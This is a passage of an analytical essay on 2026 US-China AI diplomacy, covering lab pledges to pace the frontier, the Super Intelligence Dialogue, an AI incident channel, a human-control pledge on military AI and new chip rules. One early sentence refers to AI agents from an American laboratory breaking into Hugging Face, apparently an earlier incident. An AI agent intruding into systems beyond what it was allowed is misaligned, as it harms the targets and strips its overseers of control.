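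A shared danger can also support the opposite argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If agents from an American laboratory had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, that kind of mistake can start a lasting conflict.

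### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

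These calls are striking because Anthropic and OpenAI had both cited the race with China when they asked for other policies. But the companies did not all agree. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Khanna tried to extend the effort to China by asking DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join a commitment to slow down. They did not answer by his 22 September deadline. A hardliner could cite their silence as proof that China would exploit an American pause. IANS reports that Khanna instead told the companies that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty. He also accused them of supporting China's military and taking part in human rights abuses, which may have made it harder for them to cooperate.

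Private companies in China may have been unwilling to make promises to an American congressman without their government's permission, so their silence does not show that Beijing had decided to race.

The American government has so far refused to slow down AI development. Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November, he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

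Trump's position limits what the companies can offer Beijing. Amodei and Altman can slow work at their own labs, but they cannot promise that the Pentagon or another company will do the same. A Chinese moderate who cited their restraint would have to explain why the president had rejected it.

### The US-China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. By 21 September, officials had discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The leaders then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents,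 according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

The channel could keep a misread accident from starting a conflict. If Beijing suspected an attack and asked about it, Washington would at least know that its action had looked hostile. It could then explain what had happened, though this would help only if Beijing believed the explanation.

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

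Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety and for AI always to remain under human control. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions neither a separate session of the dialogue nor an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in any form beyond the leaders' meeting.

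The agreement on military decisions is useful, but it is not the kind of risky concession that reassures a rival in Kydd's model, because a government that wanted dominance could sign it and keep racing. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and neither side described a way to check compliance.

### How hardliners reacted

It is harder to say how hardliners received the dialogue. Mast and Banks voiced their fears of a Chinese lead three months before the White House announced the dialogue, so their remarks were not a reaction to it. On the other side of the debate, a group of House Democrats publicly called for AI diplomacy with China a week before the announcement (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

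In Beijing, even the coverage in *Global Times*, a state newspaper known for its nationalism, was mild. It quoted a scholar, He Weiwen, who wanted Washington to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced, by which he meant new American chip rules, not the dialogue. Chinese hardliners may have said more in private, but there is no public sign that the talks weakened or strengthened them.

The chip rules had come out on 16 November, three days before the summit, and were meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of news reports, Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Bessent was therefore promoting the dialogue while also pressing for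 tighter controls, which makes him hard to classify as a hardliner or a moderate.

If the loop were strong, the new American rules would probably have made Xi less willing to deal with Trump. Instead he met Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing saw that divisions in Washington were behind the rules and so had a reason to stay close to Trump. On this reading, American pressure made Xi more conciliatory, at least for a time. But China might retaliate if the controls continue to tighten.

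Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and nothing he promised in Shenzhen binds his successor.
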